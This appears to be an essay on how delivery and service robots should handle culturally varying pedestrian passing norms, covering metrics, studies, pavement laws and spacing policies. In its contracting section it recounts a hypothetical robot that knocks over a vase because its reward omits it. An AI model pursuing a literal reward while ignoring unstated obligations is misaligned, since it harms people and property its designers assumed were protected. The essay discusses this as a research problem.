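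Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3% of the pairs right and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%, compared with about 11% for random guessing. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score rose to 45.3%, so difficulty interpreting images explains only part of the failure. The models did worst on countries of the Global South, including India, Indonesia and Kenya. Extra training on 64,000 images nearly doubled one small model's score, from 14.9% to 27.7%, which suggests that more data on local norms would help.

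Video is closer to what a robot sees. In *VideoNorms*, Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed seven models clips from American and Chinese television series and asked whether the characters kept or broke a given norm. The models did worse on the Chinese clips. They also had more trouble citing nonverbal evidence, such as gaze, gesture and distance, than spoken evidence, which is a bad sign for a robot that has to judge spacing. Some of the gap between countries may come from the test material, since all three annotators agreed on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones. However, the researchers tested the models only on items where most annotators agreed.

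The language of the instruction may also matter. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) found a Western bias in how models interpret images and traced part of it to the text the models were trained on. Prompting in a language closer to the culture could reduce the bias, especially if that language was well represented in the training data. But *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) cites evidence that models answer worse in local languages than in English, even about local culture. A robot in Nairobi might therefore respond differently to the same request in Swahili and in English.

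Even a model trained on all the literature on spacing could present Hall's zones as universal or repeat the mistaken worldwide average of 135 centimetres. Someone would have to compare its answers with measurements from the place where the robot works.

### Four adjustable styles

SoGuDiff, the planner by Schaible and colleagues that learns from handwritten costs, lets an operator adjust four aspects of the robot's behavior, each on a scale from −1 to +1: how much distance to keep, which side to pass on, how readily to yield, and how strongly to avoid splitting groups. The operator can change these settings while the robot is running, without retraining it.

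SoGuDiff uses a diffusion model, which starts from a random path and corrects it in small steps until it looks like the paths in its training data. At each step, the program calculates one correction for the scene alone and one for the scene with each style, then exaggerates the difference:

correction = scene only + Σ wᵢ × (scene with style i − scene only)

The styles in use get equal weights wᵢ, which always add up to 5. Each training example varied only one style, so the program has to combine styles that never appeared together in training.

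The table shows what two of the settings did in 500 simulated scenes, with the other three left at zero each time. Distance is the average distance to the nearest pedestrian over the whole run. Side runs from −1 (always passing on the left) to +1 (always on the right).

| Setting | Distance, when the operator changes distance | Side, when the operator changes side |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.27 m | −0.71 |
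| −0.5 | 2.29 m | −0.68 |
| 0 | 2.38 m | +0.07 |
| +0.5 | 2.75 m | +0.74 |
| +1 | 3.28 m | +0.76 |

The side setting works almost like a switch, which suits a convention with two options. On average, turning the distance setting all the way up moves the robot 90 centimetres farther away, but turning it all the way down brings it only 11 centimetres closer.

The settings also interfere with each other. With all four at +1, the robot's average distance from people is 2.87 metres instead of 3.28, partly because each style then gets only a quarter of the weight. Turning up the other three settings to make the robot more considerate would therefore bring it closer to people.

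Schaible and colleagues reproduced some of the styles on a real robot, including passing on the left and right, but did not ask people to rate them. The operator chooses the values and has only complaints or measurements to show whether they are right. In Osaka, where pedestrians clearly keep left, the operator could set the passing side before the robot's first trip. To set the distance, she would have to run the robot at several settings and measure the gaps it leaves, because the average distance over a run is a poor guide to how close the robot comes when it passes someone.

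## Testing whether a robot keeps the local norm

An operator in Osaka can measure how far her robot stays from people, but she also needs to know whether people there accept that distance. Researchers usually evaluate a robot by calculating metrics from its path or by asking people to rate it. Path metrics take less work, but most of them would not change if the robot kept to the wrong side of a walkway.

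### The usual measures

Minimum distance is the smallest gap between the robot and a person during a run. It doesn't show which of them made the gap, so the robot's score improves when a visitor flattens herself against the wall to let it pass.

Time in each zone is the share of a run that the robot spends within Hall's intimate, personal, social or public distance of the nearest person. This share depends on the length of the route. Suppose a robot driving at 0.6 metres a second passes an oncoming visitor walking at 1.2 metres a second, with 90 centimetres between their centres. They are within 1.2 metres of each other, the outer edge of Hall's personal zone, for about 0.9 seconds. That is 4% of a 20-second run but 2% of a 40-second one, although the pass is the same for the visitor.

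Social work is a measure based on the social force model. It adds up the strength of the model's simulated pushes over the whole run, both from people and obstacles on the robot and from the robot on everyone within five metres. A higher total is supposed to mean more disturbance.

Raj and colleagues measured how close the robot's path was to one that a person took or steered in the same situation.

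Finally, researchers can ask for ratings, either from people who met the robot or from people who watched a recording.

The minimum distance, time in zones and social work metrics all give a pass on the left the same score as its mirror image on the right. A robot that kept right at a polite distance could therefore get excellent scores in Osaka, where people keep left. A test of the convention has to count passes on each side separately, as Johnson and Kuipers did with their wheelchair.

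### Eight principles

Researchers have used close to a hundred such metrics, which makes their results hard to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023), which followed a 2022 symposium, proposed eight principles that a test should cover. The table applies them to a hospital robot.

| Principle | What the robot should do | Example of a breach |
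|---|---|---|
| Safety | avoid harming people, other robots or the building | running over a toe |
| Comfort | avoid annoying or stressing people | following close behind a visitor |
| Legibility | make its goals easy to understand | staying in the middle until the last second |
| Politeness | be considerate | cutting someone off at a door |
| Social competency | follow local norms and conventions | keeping left where people keep right |
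| Understanding others | predict and accommodate what people do | driving between two people who are talking |
| Proactivity | take the initiative to prevent or end a standoff | waiting for a visitor who is waiting for the robot |
| Contextual appropriateness | weigh the other seven to suit the situation | dawdling politely with an emergency drug |

Context includes culture, the abilities and histories of individuals, the surroundings, the task, and whether people are alone or in groups. Francis and colleagues treat the first seven principles as goals whose weights depend on context. That works for the emergency drug, which makes politeness matter less. It works less well for passing sides, because the correct side changes between Bonn and Osaka, and changing the weights can't turn a keep-right rule into a keep-left one.

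They recommend reporting a broad set of standard metrics, with the thresholds used, but consider the gold standard to be ratings from people who experience the robot directly. The definitions also need care, because their table describes "space compliance" as the share of a path spent closer to a person than some threshold, so a robot that crowded people would score as more compliant. Presumably they mean the share spent further away.

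### Eleven metrics and 70 raters

If some metrics reliably matched people's ratings, researchers could save surveys for final tests. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) checked eleven metrics for this. They ran a wheeled robot through eight situations, such as passing someone in a corridor or turning a blind corner, three times each time with different planner settings. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France watched overhead animations of the 24 runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it adjusted in advance to avoid people.

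| Metric | Link with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Average distance to the closest person | among the strongest |
| Time in intimate and social zones | among the strongest |
| Time to reach the goal | strong, and the only metric linked to smoothness |
| Average speed | linked only to avoiding people in advance |
| Social work | no consistent link |
| Path length | little use |
| Total turning | no consistent link, though the researchers expected it to reflect smoothness |

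Distance therefore seems reasonable for screening out bad planners. But the researchers had given some planners an extra penalty for coming near people, so distance was likely to be one of the main differences between the runs. A correlation also can't show how much distance is enough. Raters in Turin and Osaka could both prefer wider gaps and still disagree about whether 60 centimetres is acceptable.

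Trepella and colleagues also looked for the best combination of metrics. They sorted the runs into two groups by their ratings, then again by their metrics, and scored how well the two groupings matched, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All eleven metrics together scored −0.04. The best of 2,047 combinations, which included social work per second, scored 0.54. With so many combinations and only 24 runs, some would match well by luck, so the winning set needs a test on new runs.

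The raters also watched dots on a screen, not a real robot. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* reports an in-person test in Taiwan. Thirty-two volunteers each walked towards a robot five times in a corridor 3.2 metres wide, while a hidden operator drove it at 1.4 or 2.8 metres a second. Comfort averaged 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Comfort was linked more strongly to the shortest projected time to collision than to minimum distance or speed, but all three links were moderate. The sideways gap had no statistically clear link with comfort, though comfort seemed highest at 0.75 to 1 metre.

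The researchers then combined six measurements into one predictor. People were comfortable in 78% of the passes it marked as comfortable and in 49% of the others. The researchers chose the predictor's thresholds using the same passes, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

### A metric learned from ratings

Another option is to train a program to predict the ratings. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) did this with 4,402 ratings of mostly simulated runs. On runs outside the training data, the program's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with people's, compared with 0.40 for minimum distance. Its scores also depended on the task, allowing closer passes by a robot looking for a fire extinguisher than by one carrying samples of a deadly virus.

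However, this metric is a poor test of local norms. To get more training data, the researchers mirrored runs left to right and kept the same ratings, which teaches the program that the passing side doesn't matter. They also kept only 22 of their 49 raters, and six of those excluded were dropped because their ratings strayed too far from the average. That filter makes sense if everyone shares one standard, but in a study of several countries it could remove the people whose norm differs from the majority's.

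Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues recorded each rater's country of residence. With many more raters, someone could train a separate metric for each country, without the mirroring, and see whether the metrics give different scores.

### Changing the simulated pedestrians

A robot's score also depends on the people it meets. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three controllers, the programs that steer a robot, in a simulation. The first makes the robot swerve only when a collision is imminent, the second makes it pull aside early and wait, and the third assumes pedestrians will do part of the avoiding.

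To create the pedestrians, the researchers gave a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 600 invented character descriptions and asked how each person would react to a robot in eight situations. A formula turned the answers into walking speed, preferred clearance, reaction time and other settings. For 202 of the characters, the researchers then changed only the time pressure, from none or moderate to a deadline. They asked the questions again and reran the same encounters.

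When the controllers were ranked by the robot's travel time, 8.6% of the pairwise rankings reversed, compared with 22.4% when they were ranked by the average delay to pedestrians and 23.9% when they were ranked by the delay to the most delayed tenth of pedestrians. A company that looked only at travel time could therefore miss that it had chosen the wrong controller for a crowd in a hurry.

Part of the contrast may come from how close the controllers were to begin with.

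| Average over all simulated crowds | Swerves late | Yields early | Shares the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Delay to pedestrians | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |

The average delays differ by at most 0.6 seconds, so a small change can reverse their order. Tan and colleagues counted any lead of more than 0.02 seconds, a difference no pedestrian would notice.

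In a separate comparison of five crowds, 28.4% of the rankings by average delay reversed from one crowd to another. After the researchers shuffled the walking profiles among the characters, which left little reason for the crowds to differ, 19.8% still reversed. Much of the effect in this comparison may come from which individuals happened to meet the robot.

Tan and colleagues did not vary culture. They left demographic details out of the prompts and warn that their crowds don't represent particular cities or cultures. They also didn't calibrate the characters' answers against real pedestrians' movements. The study gives a good reason to test planners on more than one crowd and to measure pedestrians' delays, but it can't show how much the planners' rankings would change between Germany and Japan.

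### What the metrics miss at an airport

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two commercial cleaning robots for six hours at a large European airport. The robots mostly avoided collisions, but passengers and staff did a lot of work to make room for them.

In one clip, a robot stopped in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child, and they all stopped too. After a few seconds they walked round the robot, but it started moving again, into the mother's new path, and she had to pull her child along to get past. A collision count would be zero, and the robot's stop might even look considerate.

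At a café, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, wiggled and then went round the queue, which made the third person step aside. Outside the toilets, a robot drove between a couple and their luggage, and they had to grab their bags. A measure of distance to the nearest person would miss the order of the queue and who owned the bags. At a gate, a robot got stuck among passengers leaving a plane until the cleaning supervisor drove it away.

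In several of these cases, people made the space themselves, but a distance metric would credit the robot for it. This can also hide a safety problem. Francis and colleagues report that some robots with a good record around their developers later collided with visitors, probably because the developers had learned to keep clear.

Brown and colleagues chose their clips because they were revealing, so the clips can't be used to estimate how common such trouble is. But researchers could count the same events elsewhere, recording how often people stop, step aside, move their belongings or call for staff.

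### Two robots in two countries

Nobody seems to have tested whether a robot tuned to one country's passing habits does better in that country than a robot tuned to another country's habits. The US–Israel collision study and ACME compared people, not tuned robots. Eresha and colleagues tested an Arab and a German setting on both groups, but their robots approached people instead of passing them. Trovato, Zecca and colleagues tested Arabic- and Japanese-style robots in both Egypt and Japan, but they studied greetings (*Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction*, 2013).

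The missing experiment would apply the same crossed design to passing. Researchers would measure how people pass each other in country A and country B, tune one robot to each, and run both robots in both countries. The robots should look the same, drive at the same speed and start turning at the same distance. Researchers should not test the robots at the sites where they tuned them, or a robot might perform better because it suits a particular building.

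If people keep right in A and left in B, the side the robot keeps to could easily hide any effect of clearance. The researchers would therefore need four versions of the robot, one for each combination of side and clearance.

Researchers should judge the robots by how far people step aside, how long the robot delays them and how often the robot and the person choose the same side, rather than by how closely the robots match the local average gap. If that average is 60 centimetres, a robot tuned to leave 60 centimetres will do well whether or not anyone cares about the distance. Afterwards, researchers could ask passers-by whether they felt comfortable and, separately, whether the robot had done anything it shouldn't have, which is closer to a test of a norm.

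Raw ratings from two countries are hard to compare because people may differ in how readily they accept robots, even before seeing one move. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 345 people in Germany and Japan a picture of a cleaning robot and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. German participants averaged 5.74 out of 7 and Japanese participants 5.44. Researchers running the test should therefore compare the two robots within each country first, and then compare those differences between countries. The table shows three invented sets of ratings.

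| Outcome | A's robot in A | B's robot in A | A's robot in B | B's robot in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to the country helps | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| One robot is better everywhere | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| The countries rate differently, but tuning makes no difference | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

### How many passes and how many sites

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 10 centimetres between two average gaps, and single gaps have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. The number of passes needed in each group is

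n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 10² ≈ 141

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That sample size is enough to compare how people pass each other in A and B. The crossed experiment compares two differences, which doubles the variance. If the spread is the same, detecting a 10-centimetre gap between those differences, for example in how far people step aside, would take about 282 passes with each robot in each country, or roughly 1,130 in total for two robots in both countries.

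These figures assume that every pass is independent, but passes in the same corridor resemble each other. If average gaps at sites within a country have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the variance of a country's average is

5²/k + 30²/(k × m)

where k is the number of sites and m is the number of passes at each. More passes reduce only the second term. The table shows what the simple comparison between countries would then need.

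| Sites per country | Passes per site | Passes per country |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no number is enough | – |
| 5 | about 130 | about 650 |
| 8 | 35 | 280 |
| 10 | 24 | 240 |

In practice the researchers would need slightly more sites, since a few sites give only a rough estimate of how much sites vary. Running both robots at every site helps a great deal, because a narrow corridor affects both robots and its effect mostly cancels out when the two are compared. The researchers would still need several sites, because tuning might matter more in some buildings than in others.

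### Results that would count against cultural tuning

The same robot performing best in both countries would be the clearest evidence against tuning robots by country. Finding no difference would also be evidence against it, but only if the experiment were large enough to rule out a difference that matters. With 20 passes per group, finding no difference would mean very little.

If a robot's passing side mattered but its clearance didn't, manufacturers would still have a reason to set the side by country, but no reason to copy national personal-space distances into a costmap.

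Tuning could also help for reasons that have little to do with nationality. If the best clearance differed as much between two hospitals in A as between A and B, country would be the wrong unit to tune for. Comparing one pair of countries wouldn't be enough to decide this. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021), a survey of 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, found that preferences differed even among countries with similar cultural backgrounds.

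The researchers should repeat the measurements after a month or so, once people are used to the robots. If an advantage disappeared by then, it would matter mainly in places such as airports, where most people meet the robot only once.

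## Fixed default, local calibration or learning

Nobody has run the crossed experiment yet, so companies that put robots on pavements have to choose a spacing policy without its results. They can use one fixed default everywhere, set a few numbers for each place, or train the robot on what people do, although legislators have already made part of this choice for them.

### What the law already settles

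Japan began allowing delivery robots on pavements on 1 April 2023. According to METI, the country's economy ministry, a robot may be up to 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, and must be unable to exceed 6 kilometres an hour. It uses the same routes as pedestrians, obeys pedestrian signals and must give way to pedestrians. Its operator must notify the prefecture's public safety commission in advance.

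Several American states allow much faster robots. The figures in the table come from the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 986* (2026), the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* and Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*.

| Place | Top speed on pavements | Duty towards people |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6 km/h | give way |
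| Georgia | 7 mph (11 km/h), up from 4 mph | give way, and make a sound when moving within six feet |
| Virginia | 10 mph (16 km/h) | act as a pedestrian would have to, and do not block the way |
| Pennsylvania | 12 mph (19 km/h) | give way |

Speed limits affect spacing indirectly. The robot in the Woven City experiment changed lanes eight metres before reaching people, which gave them five seconds' notice. At 12 miles an hour, the same eight metres would give them 1.2 seconds.

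San Francisco was stricter, settling in 2017 on permits for testing after a city supervisor proposed a complete ban. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* gives the limits as three robots per permit holder and nine in the whole city. In Louisiana, by contrast, a law that took effect in May 2026 stops local governments from prohibiting delivery robots but lets them regulate the robots for public safety (Louisiana Legislature, 2026).

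Neither Virginia's section on delivery robots nor METI's summary specifies a passing distance or which side to take when meeting someone on a pavement. Georgia's six feet (1.8 metres) is only the distance at which the robot has to make itself heard. A manufacturer that obeys all these laws still has to choose the passing distance.

### One rule everywhere

The best case for a fixed default is that inspectors and pedestrians can know in advance what the robot will do, people will get used to it, and robots can follow their own conventions instead of imitating ours.

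If every robot of one model keeps right and leaves 80 centimetres of space, an inspector only has to test the rule once. Japan's rules already provide for checks on robots. The Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023) explains that the police need to know beforehand where a remote operator works and how to make contact, because the operator is not beside the robot. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和５年４月１日から人や物を運ぶロボットが公道を通行します* (2023), each robot must also display its registration number and have an emergency stop button.

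But uniform software also spreads mistakes. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a cluster of robots from the company Coco blocked a Chicago sidewalk in 2026. Coco blamed an error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to a statement quoted in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). A defender of fixed defaults could reply that Coco had to find only one fault, and says it cleared the robots within minutes. With a hundred separately tuned robots, its engineers might have had to check a hundred settings.

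That is fair, but it only supports keeping the settings on record. An inspector can check "keep left, 70 centimetres" in Osaka as easily as "keep right, 80 centimetres" in Bonn. A robot that keeps right in Osaka will surprise the people walking towards it, even if its engineers can predict its movements.

People let familiar robots come closer, which is good evidence that they get used to them. The Japanese government is counting on a similar change. In *Automated Delivery Robots to Operate on Public Roads from April 2023* (2023), METI calls it important to make pedestrians more aware of the robots and promises to work on social acceptance. Brown and colleagues cite a study of Tallinn, where some passers-by even helped delivery robots by freeing them when they got stuck in the snow.

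However, airport passengers have little time to get used to a cleaning robot, and the cleaners had to supervise the robots on top of their own work. Brown and colleagues do acknowledge that the delays were short and that the people involved considered the robots a success. So adaptation is a decent argument for a fixed clearance, at least among hospital staff, but a poor one for a fixed passing side, because people in Osaka would have to pass robots on the opposite side from the one they use with each other.

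Robots might not need to follow human customs at all. In Manila Bulletin's *Japan rolls out humble and lovable delivery robots*, Hisashi Taniguchi, president of the Japanese robotics firm ZMP, calls delivery robots "newcomers in human society" and wants them to be humble. New Hampshire law requires a kind of humility. Under the General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*, a robot on a sidewalk has a pedestrian's rights and duties, except that it must yield to pedestrians. A rule that robots must yield could work in any country and would settle many standoffs.

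Anyone can stop a robot that always gives way. In October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, after she stood in front of a delivery robot and refused to move. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they charged her with disorderly conduct, which she plans to dispute. She was protesting about delivery workers' jobs, so no passing distance would have satisfied her. But her case raises the question of whether people have any duty to make room for a machine that is supposed to give way to them.

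A stopped robot is also ambiguous, because people can't tell whether it is yielding or stuck. Even so, a separate convention for robots seems reasonable for yielding, since people have no firm rule for it. It makes much less sense for choosing which side to pass on, because people often follow a rule for that already.

### A few local numbers

The argument for local calibration rests on two premises: norms differ between places, and a few parameters capture most of the difference.

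The side on which people pass clearly differs, since people keep right in Bonn and left in Osaka. The evidence that clearance differs between cultures is weaker, because sites in different countries also differ in width and crowding. But a robot that stays in one building can often ignore the cause of a local habit. If people there keep left, it should keep left, whether they learned the habit from traffic or from each other. The cause matters when a company reuses the robot's settings elsewhere.

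Osaka is a problem for the second premise because any single setting for the whole city would be wrong somewhere. Pedestrians there keep left in the underground corridors, but on a road with no pavement a robot has to keep to the right-hand edge. If it doesn't, the police instruct the operator to move it there, according to the Osaka Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作者に対する指示の基準*.

An engineer can handle this by storing one passing side for each kind of place, which is still a short list. If 90% of people use the same side, about seven encounters are enough to identify it, so five kinds of place would need about 35. Companies already send robots to survey an area before starting work there. Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* describes a planned pilot in which Avride, the company whose robot Marvin blocked, would use one or two machines to map sidewalks for food delivery.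 Those machines could easily record which side people pass on as well.

### What knowing the place is worth

Suppose people's preferred clearances have a standard deviation of 0.30 metres within a place, and the averages of different places have one of 0.10 metres. These are the illustrative figures from the blending example. If a robot uses the worldwide average everywhere, its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the gap it leaves and the gap each person prefers, is

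0.30² + 0.10² = 0.10 m²

If the robot knows the local average, the second term disappears and the squared error is 0.09 m². The typical error, its square root, falls from 32 to 30 centimetres.

Suppose people keep right in half of all places and left in the other half, and 90% follow the local custom. A robot that always keeps right takes the wrong side for 10 of every 100 people where the custom is to keep right and for 90 where it is to keep left, or 50 on average. A robot set to the local custom takes the wrong side for only 10.

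| | Fixed default | Local setting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in distance | 0.10 m² | 0.09 m² | 10% |
| People met on the wrong side, per 100 | 50 | 10 | 80% |

So a company with time to calibrate only one setting should calibrate the side. The distance figure depends on the assumed spread between places. If that spread were 0.20 metres, knowing the place would cut the error by 31%.

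Averages also don't show what happens in unusual places. If the worldwide average preference is 80 centimetres and the designer wants to give 80% of people at least as much room as they prefer, a fixed default has to be 1.07 metres.

| Local average preference | Share of people satisfied by 1.07 m | Gap that would satisfy 80% there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 94% | 0.85 m |
| 0.70 m | 89% | 0.95 m |
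| 0.80 m | 82% | 1.05 m |
| 0.90 m | 71% | 1.15 m |
| 1.00 m | 59% | 1.25 m |

If the average distances for different places follow a bell curve, about one place in six has an average above 90 centimetres. Calibrating distance is most useful in those places, and complaints may be the easiest way to identify them.

Most of the error remains even after perfect local calibration, because it comes from differences between people in the same place. A program that explained just one-ninth of that variation, for example by detecting that someone is on crutches or carrying a tray, would reduce the error as much as perfect local calibration does. Nobody knows how much of the variation such cues explain, but learning has the most potential in predicting these individual differences.

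### Rules nobody can finish writing

The argument for learning begins with the claim that nobody can write the norm down completely. Contracts have a similar problem. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what the parties should do in some situations. Practically all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation or describe each one clearly enough for a court.

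Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to machines in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They treat the reward a designer gives a machine as a contract with gaps. In one of their examples, the designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room and never mentions a vase in the way. The robot knocks it over, because going round takes longer and the reward doesn't include the vase. A human worker with the same written instructions would go round, because she knows that her job comes with unwritten obligations that law and custom enforce.

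A handwritten social cost has the same kind of gap. The airport robot drove between a couple and their luggage, presumably because nobody had given it a cost for doing so. An engineer could add one, but the robot would then need to know whose bags they were and how to treat a bag left to hold a place in a queue.

Recorded paths won't necessarily fill the gaps, because they are incomplete too. A program that has never seen anyone walk round a suitcase has little to copy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call for more ambitious research into how to build machines that can connect an incomplete contract with the norms and institutions around it, as people do. Models trained on large amounts of text and images may have some of that ability, though the ones tested so far did badly on pictures of local customs. A supporter of learning can reply that an incomplete learned policy is still useful if it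 does better than the handwritten rules in situations that the rule writers didn't foresee.

The argument also holds only if people's behaviour reveals the norm. Recorded paths reveal only part of it, but asking people what they would object to can supply some of the rest.

Accountability is harder with a learned policy. Virginia requires each robot to carry its own number and a clearly visible way of identifying its operator, so a person with a complaint knows whom to call. But an engineer investigating the complaint may only be able to add more examples and retrain the policy, with no guarantee that this will fix the problem.

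Contract theory offers a partial answer. In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that when a contract can't cover everything, it matters who has the right to decide the cases it leaves out. Japan's rules give some of that right to people near the robot. Police officers may stop or move a robot to prevent danger, and according to METI's summary, robots must have a stop button that anyone can easily reach from the front or the back and that cuts the motor immediately. A company could also set written limits on a learned policy, such as a minimum clearance and the duty to give way, and leave the rest to the policy.

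### Travellers from everywhere

At an airport that draws its passengers evenly from all over the world, calibrating the distance locally gains nothing, because the passengers vary as much as people do worldwide. The variance around the local average is 0.10 m², the same as with the fixed default. It is still worth counting which side people pass on, because visitors tend to copy the people around them. If the count is nearly even, the robot's choice of side matters less, and showing that choice early matters more.

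Time may matter more than nationality in deciding how much clearance a robot should keep. Brown and colleagues filmed a gate that was empty when the robot began to clean and full of disembarking passengers a few moments later. A clearance averaged over the day would suit neither situation. A learned policy might detect the crowd, but it is simpler to run the robots at night where possible, as the cleaners do.

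### A wheelchair user on a narrow pavement

Rough Draft Atlanta's *New law set to bring delivery robots to Georgia* (2022) reported that the state would allow robots on sidewalks with at least a four-foot (1.22-metre) path for people with disabilities. Japan sets the same size limits for robots and electric wheelchairs, so the largest of each are 70 centimetres wide and need 1.40 metres to pass each other with no gap. They could not pass on a sidewalk only four feet wide unless one of them left it.

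Local data would not prepare a robot to pass a wheelchair user. If one passer-by in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a sample of 81 passes has a 44% chance of including none. Demonstrations also include too few wheelchair users. A fixed clearance of 80 centimetres would make the robot stop in front of a wheelchair user, which is safe but leaves her stuck, perhaps between a kerb and a wall.

A robot needs a written rule for stretches of pavement too narrow for it and a person to pass each other. Before entering, it should check that the stretch is clear and, if it isn't, wait where the pavement is wider. If they meet anyway, the robot should back out. This rule needs no cultural data because it follows from the duty to give way.

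Georgia's law requires the robot's operator to yield to "persons traveling on foot", but mentions people in wheelchairs only in the next sentence, about the warning sound. A court would probably apply the duty to wheelchair users too, but a robot programmed from the literal words might beep at someone in a wheelchair and keep coming. Pittsburgh City Paper reports that much of the opposition to Pennsylvania's law came from pedestrian and accessibility advocates.

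### Distance from outsiders

People don't always give everyone the same amount of space. In Webber's 1973 library experiment, how long white readers stayed in their seats depended partly on the race of the person intruding on their space. Suppose members of a town's majority leave 80 centimetres when they pass each other and a metre when they pass a member of a minority. A program that learns from camera images could reproduce that difference without anyone having decided that it should.

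A robot that copies its neighbours' habit of keeping further away from some people could be defended, because its job is to fit in and an extra 20 centimetres hurts nobody physically. But those people may well notice that robots keep away from them too. A fleet would also apply the slight more consistently than any crowd does, and would keep applying it after the neighbours had changed their minds.

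It is also unclear whether the extra distance people keep from outsiders is a norm. By Bicchieri's definition, people follow a social norm partly because they think others believe they should. Many people who keep away from outsiders do so without noticing, and would be embarrassed to see it written down as a rule. This suggests testing anything a robot learns about spacing by asking whether the people it applies to, insiders and outsiders alike, would accept it if the company published it.

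Handwritten rules have an advantage here, because somebody would have to enter and approve the extra 20 centimetres for the minority. Removing group labels from the training data is not enough, since clothing or skin colour in the images can stand in for them. A better approach is for the robot to respond to what people do, giving more room to anyone who moves away from it. This would also help people who want extra distance for personal reasons, such as an illness or a bad experience with a dog.

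### When robots make up much of the traffic

All three policies treat the local norm as already set before the robots arrive, but enough robots could change it. Brown and colleagues note that public spaces still contain relatively few robots, and expect the disruption to grow as the number of robots increases.

Suppose a share p of people keep right, and robots that always keep right make up a share r of the oncoming traffic. A pedestrian who wants to avoid standoffs does better by switching to the right once more than half of the traffic is there, which happens when

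r > (½ − p) / (1 − p)

Where only 10% of people keep right, robots that keep right would have to make up 44% of the traffic to make that the convention. Where 41% of people keep right, as in the webcam footage from Jerusalem, 15% would be enough. These figures assume that the robots never change sides and that people keep to the same side for robots as for other people. If people can recognise a robot from a distance, they may develop a separate habit for it. Still, a manufacturer whose robots always keep to one side could unintentionally change a weak convention.

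Clearance could also shrink gradually, without a tipping point. If robots reset their gap every month to the average they measured, and people in the building got used to them and accepted 5% less each time, a gap of 80 centimetres would shrink to 43 within a year without anyone asking for the change. Learned policies that retrain on recent recordings have the same weakness. A fixed minimum clearance that the software cannot change would stop this gradual shrinking. Cities can also limit the number of robots, as San Francisco did, although local governments in Louisiana can no longer set the limit at zero.
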